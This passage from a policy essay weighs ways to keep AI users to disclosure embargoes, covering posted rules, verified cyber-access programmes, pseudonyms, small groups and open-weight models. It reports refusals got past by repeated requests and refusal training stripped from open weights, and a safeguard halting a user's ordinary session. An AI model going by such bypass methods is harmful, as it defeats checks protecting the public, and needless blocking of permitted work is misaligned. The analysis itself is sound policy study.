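| Keeping the Pentagon Papers secret | About 7,000 pages of history | The government could not satisfy the Supreme Court | A general appeal to national security | None in sight | Ellsberg tried senators first, without success |

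These conditions help answer the historical objection. Under them, Ellsberg and Galileo had little reason to defer. Galileo's astronomy endangered nobody, and his critics put him on trial. An AI user who wants to publish an exploit before people have a patch has much more reason to wait.

The request about mirror bacteria has no end date, but a fixed one would make little sense if the danger is permanent. A date for reviewing the evidence would be enough. It would also reduce the risk that researchers keep complying after most of them have privately changed their minds, as the scientists in Weatherall and O'Connor's model did.

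Experts find it hardest to state their reasons when the explanation would reveal the danger. Dan Kaminsky could explain his 2008 embargo privately to two critics, but not to a million people. Experts in his position can publish their reasons once a fix is out, so that outsiders can judge whether to trust them the next time. Biologists who want to keep a method secret forever can't do this, so outsiders have to trust them on much less evidence.

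## What could carry restraint to anonymous users?

AI users can defer to experts only if they know what the experts have asked for. The simplest proposal is therefore to tell newcomers the norm at the point where they might break it. This would replace one function of membership, which informed biologists of their own norm in 1974.

### Telling newcomers the rule

The best evidence comes from r/science, a Reddit community for discussing research, which in 2016 had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016; full paper 2019) describes a randomised trial there. For 29 days, some discussions carried a message at the top. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the message listed what moderators would remove, such as jokes,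 abuse and medical advice, and gave the number of moderators. The moderators hid the message from themselves so it could not influence which comments they removed. The trial covered 2,190 discussions and 18,264 comments by newcomers.

The message raised the chance that a newcomer's comment followed the rules by 8.4 percentage points, from 52.5% to about 61%. It also increased the number of newcomer comments by 70% on average, so the total number of rule-breaking comments may have risen. On those averages, discussions that would have had 100 newcomer comments, about 48 of them rule-breaking, would instead have 170, about 66 of them rule-breaking.

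Matias points out that the software could observe only people who commented. The message may have changed who joined in rather than how individuals behaved. It also told people that moderators were watching, so part of the effect may have come from the threat of removal.

The message cut the share of comments that broke the rules by about 18%. A reduction of that size would do little to prevent a harm that a single violation can cause. Suppose 1,000 of a million AI users were going to ignore the norm, and a warning reduced that number by the same proportion. About 823 would still ignore it, and the risk for an act with V = −3 would fall only from 74% to 67%. Keeping that risk to 10% would require 99.992% compliance.

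The same improvement helps more when there are many separate secrets. With 1,000 software flaws, four finders for each and V = −1, raising compliance from 52.5% to 60.9% would cut the number of flaws that become public from about 269 to 226. That is a decent reduction for a few lines of text, if people who find flaws respond as Reddit users did.

General appeals to behave well seem unlikely to restrain anonymous users. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) tested seven kinds of message on 4,081 people using an imitation social media feed. Some messages described what other people do or approve of, and another drew attention to reputation. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. Participants saw these messages once, on entering, whereas r/science put specific rules above each discussion and had moderators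 to enforce them. This study and the r/science study differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered.

I don't know of a similar trial with people who find software flaws. A bounty platform could run one by showing half of its new users a short explanation of embargoes and comparing how many in each half waited.

A warning would probably help most with people like petecooper, who leaked the PHP news without knowing about the embargo. Projects can put reporting instructions beside their code, and an AI assistant that notices a flaw could advise its user to report it privately. But a public appeal for silence reveals that there is a secret to look for, as Dan Kaminsky's did in 2008. General instructions avoid this problem because they apply before anyone has found anything.

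### Membership with an identity check

AI companies have begun to recreate formal membership for security work. Anthropic's generally available models block most such work, because the skills that help a defender find a flaw also help an attacker use it. Security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions through a programme that the company enlarged on 6 October, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains. The current rules, in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, set out three tiers:

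| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and flight software | Up to 25 |

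An individual needs a paid account and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access they must also confirm that they run background checks and show evidence of experience, such as professional certificates or published research. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for the highest tier.

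Anthropic normally keeps members' data to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Members therefore risk losing access and are easier to identify. In the earlier example, a user who could gain attention worth $500 by posting a flaw chose to wait when the chance of identification rose from 1% to 60%. Retained records could have a similar effect, since Anthropic might be able to match a published exploit to the session that produced it.

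However, the programme is aimed at attacks. It explicitly forbids activities such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, but not publishing a flaw before there is a fix. A member who did that in good faith might not lose access. Anthropic could close this gap by making coordinated disclosure a condition of membership.

OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, individuals can verify their identity, companies can apply on behalf of a team, and those who prove they are defenders can reach further tiers. Since 1 September, individual members have also had to log in with a passkey stored in hardware, which makes a verified account harder to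 steal. Those who don't comply return to ordinary access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI restricts its specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, more tightly. Only a small number of approved customers could use it at its launch in November, Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

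Companies treat biology separately from security work. Anthropic's biology safeguards still apply to users approved for security work. OpenAI announced a special access programme for vetted life-science and biodefence customers when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Such a programme suits universities and drug companies, which already have safety staff and records to show, much better than people working at home. Suppliers could also require several people to approve an especially dangerous request.

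The results published so far measure how useful the models are to security defenders. Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations Anthropic's Mythos models, found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Anthropic found another 5,500 by October through its own scans of open-source software, and more than 33,000 flaws overall have so far been rated high or critical. The company believes the true total is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

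These numbers are impressive, but they don't show that verification restrained anyone. To show that, we would need to know how often members misused their access or broke embargoes, how often the company caught them, and how similar people behaved without verification.

Verified groups may not stay small either. Glasswing began with about 50 partners and added about 150 in June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. If 200,000 people could each commit a breach with V = −3, about 99.96% of them would have to comply to keep the risk at 10%. These people would not know one another, even though the company would know their names.

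### What does verification cost, and who is left out?

Members give up some privacy in return for access. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the bargain as closer surveillance in exchange for models without their usual filters. By default, Anthropic requires that people be able to review activity its automated systems flag. Some organisations have an exemption from data retention that an independent researcher is unlikely to get. Retention also complicates embargoes, because a researcher who uses the model to study a secret flaw leaves a record of it with another company.

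People who have not joined a verification programme can find ordinary work interrupted. Van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes how a safeguard stopped Claude mid-session and handed the work to a weaker model. The safeguards check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user did not write can trigger them. Van de Meer applied for verification the same day. An experienced administrator knows what such a programme is for, but a student who has stumbled on a flaw may try another model instead.

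Independent researchers are also eligible for less access than organisations. Anthropic offers them only Defense Access, which covers confirming a flaw and independent bug bounty work but not developing exploits. A small testing firm without a recognised credential needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers. Reuters describes the researchers eligible for the lowest tier as having a record of reported vulnerabilities. Anthropic's own rules do not include that condition for individuals, but if reviewers apply it, they will turn away the first-time finders who can now find flaws because of AI.

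Decisions about access also give AI companies power over their customers' competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage alongside talent and data. A security firm that loses access could lose business to one that keeps it. This makes exclusion a strong sanction and is a good reason to allow appeals to someone outside the company. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but the new application also goes to Anthropic.

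Governments can take access away from people who have done nothing wrong. In June 2026 a directive from President Trump barred foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes the security expert Alex Stamos as saying that almost nobody in the industry believed the action had a factual basis. Later versions of both models are now available, but users whose access depends on their nationality have less reason to think that good behaviour will protect that access.

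### Reputations under a pseudonym

A persistent pseudonym offers some of the benefits of a verified name without requiring users to show identification. In the laboratory games described earlier, keeping the same partner encouraged people to cooperate even when they didn't know the partner's name.

Bug bounty platforms already attach a record to each username. HackerOne awards points for valid reports and deducts them for bad ones, and companies can use these records when they invite people to private programmes. A platform could also record whether the person behind a username had kept past embargoes, so that strangers could see their history of restraint.

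Anonymous users are hard to hold to a norm of restraint because they can easily open new accounts. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, studies this problem. In their model, people who can change names freely will cooperate if everyone distrusts newcomers until they build up a good record, because starting again then means losing the trust they have earned. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement could achieve substantially more cooperation. However, honest newcomers face the same distrust. If AI brings in millions of them, that is a heavy burden, and some will give up on private reporting because nobody answers them.

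One remedy is to limit each person to a single pseudonym. Friedman and Resnick suggested that an authority could issue certificates that nobody could trace to a legal name. *Personhood Credentials*, a 2024 paper by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, develops a similar idea for an internet full of AI-run accounts. A service could ban someone permanently without learning who they were. But somebody still has to check each person once, which excludes people without accepted documents. Holders can also sell or lend their credentials.

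Even a valuable pseudonym restrains only some people, depending on why they publish. Someone who publishes a flaw for credit has to use the name that will receive it, which puts that name's record at risk. But someone who sincerely wants to warn the public can use a throwaway account and protect their established name. Pseudonyms therefore restrain people who want credit better than people who mistakenly believe they ought to publish, and the unilateralist's curse is mostly about the second group.

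A long record of useful work can also hide malicious intent. Someone calling themselves Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing to XZ Utils, a widely used open-source compression tool, and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024, Jia Tan added a hidden way into other people's computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it because logins had become about half a second slower. As far as anyone can tell, Jia Tan was malicious from the start and built a reputation in order to exploit it.

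### Smaller groups and the people outside them

Open-source projects, community laboratories and professional bodies can supply the personal contact that a mass public lacks. They would be the small groups in Elinor Ostrom's nested arrangement. A project's maintainers can explain to someone who finds a security flaw why a fix will take six weeks, and the manager of a shared laboratory can question an experiment before it starts.

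OpenAI has proposed a structure of this kind for serious flaws, based on its experience with PHP. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes how maintainers, researchers and technical partners would first confirm the flaw and build a fix. Distributors and other organisations that protect many users would hear next, then governments, then a wider circle of providers. OpenAI would judge whether an organisation should hear early by its protective role, the time it needs and its ability to handle sensitive information. The maintainers would make the final decision, and each participant would get only the details its job required.

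This would limit how many people know the full secret for as long as possible. It would also address part of the dispute between Chainguard and the PHP team. Under OpenAI's plan, participants would reconsider the release date after a leak or an attack. An organisation that thought it had seen an attack would have reason to alert the group, but would not automatically be free to publish. Nobody has tested whether companies would respect this limit when their own customers were in danger. OpenAI is still asking maintainers and others how to weigh early notice against the risk of leaks.

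Maintainers need time and tools to run groups like these. Anthropic offers free periodic scanning for critical open-source projects and six months of free access to its models for eligible maintainers and contributors. It also agrees on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. This support may help maintainers cope with the shorter embargoes that start in 2027, but it does little to reach a finder who has never contacted the project.

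A project can make some of those finders temporary members by replying quickly to their first report with a release date, a reason for waiting and a promise of credit. Community laboratories find it harder to reach people, because someone with equipment at home has no need to contact them. Professional bodies mostly reach people who want a career in the field. Their membership may become more valuable, though, because Anthropic accepts a testing firm's full membership of FIRST, an international association of security response teams, as evidence for Red Team Access.

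The people who join such groups are probably the easiest to restrain. Suppose groups reached 900,000 of a million capable people, and all of them kept the norm. At V = −3, about 135 of the other 100,000 would still wrongly approve of the act. Groups would have prevented most breaches, but at least one would still happen.

### What open-weight models take away

Anyone who dislikes a supplier's conditions can download an open-weight model instead. The supplier of a closed model can monitor users, block requests, ban accounts and withdraw the model. AISI explains that developers permanently lose these options once they release a model's weights. They can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often reverse that training easily. AISI met few refusals in its tests, and got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's by repeating the request a few times.

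Cost is a small obstacle. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with closed models, about $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, DeepSeek's model got less far than the best closed models.

A supplier's restrictions may last only briefly. The Chinese company Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws, and at first gave it only to selected security partners. After two weeks of safety evaluation with them, Z.ai released the weights for anyone to download, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. The model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It scored below both on a test of developing exploits.

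Limiting who may use one closed model can still help, so Uren (2026) goes a little too far in concluding, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that arguments over such limits have lost their point. Even a few months' head start lets defenders find and fix software flaws before attackers have equally good tools, and each fix keeps protecting everyone who installs it. Project Glasswing's partners seem to have used the time well. A head start helps much less with a dangerous method in biology, because nobody can patch it.

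Restrictions also give some people a reason to switch models, especially those who fail verification, refuse to show identification or live in an excluded country. Many of them will be harmless, and AISI notes that open-weight models have benefits, including privacy and independence from a supplier. But the people most determined to act alone will probably be among those who leave, and the supplier will no longer be able to see what they do.

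### Spreading a norm or replacing it

A measure spreads a norm if people would still hold back when they had the means to act. It replaces the norm with control if they hold back only because a tool or supplier stops them. Imagining that a user switches to an open-weight model is a simple way to tell the two apart:

| Measure | Support it stands in for | What remains after the switch |
|---|---|---|
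| Posted rules | Hearing the norm as a member | Knowledge of the rule |
| Verified access | Membership and reputation | Fear of losing the account, if the supplier can learn of a breach |
| Persistent pseudonym | Reputation | The value of the name, unless the user acts under a new one |
| Smaller group | Peer contact and membership | Ties to other members |
| Blocked requests | None | Nothing, unless the block taught the user something |

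Control has an advantage over norms because it can also stop careless, uninformed and malicious users. But control lasts only as long as the mechanism that provides it, as when DJI removed the block that had kept its drones out of restricted areas. The free safety test for drone flyers physically prevents nothing, but a flyer who has taken it knows the rules whichever drone they buy.

Control can also weaken a norm that already exists. For *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Lateness at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after they dropped the fine. Parents seem to have started treating lateness as something they could buy rather than as an imposition on the staff. AI users might similarly come to assume that anything a model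 will do is acceptable, though nobody has shown that they do.

Suppliers could reduce this risk by giving reasons when they block a request. Users who are told only that a request was blocked learn to rephrase it or change models. If the message also explains who could be hurt, how to report a flaw privately and when publication would be acceptable, it might still influence users after they switch.
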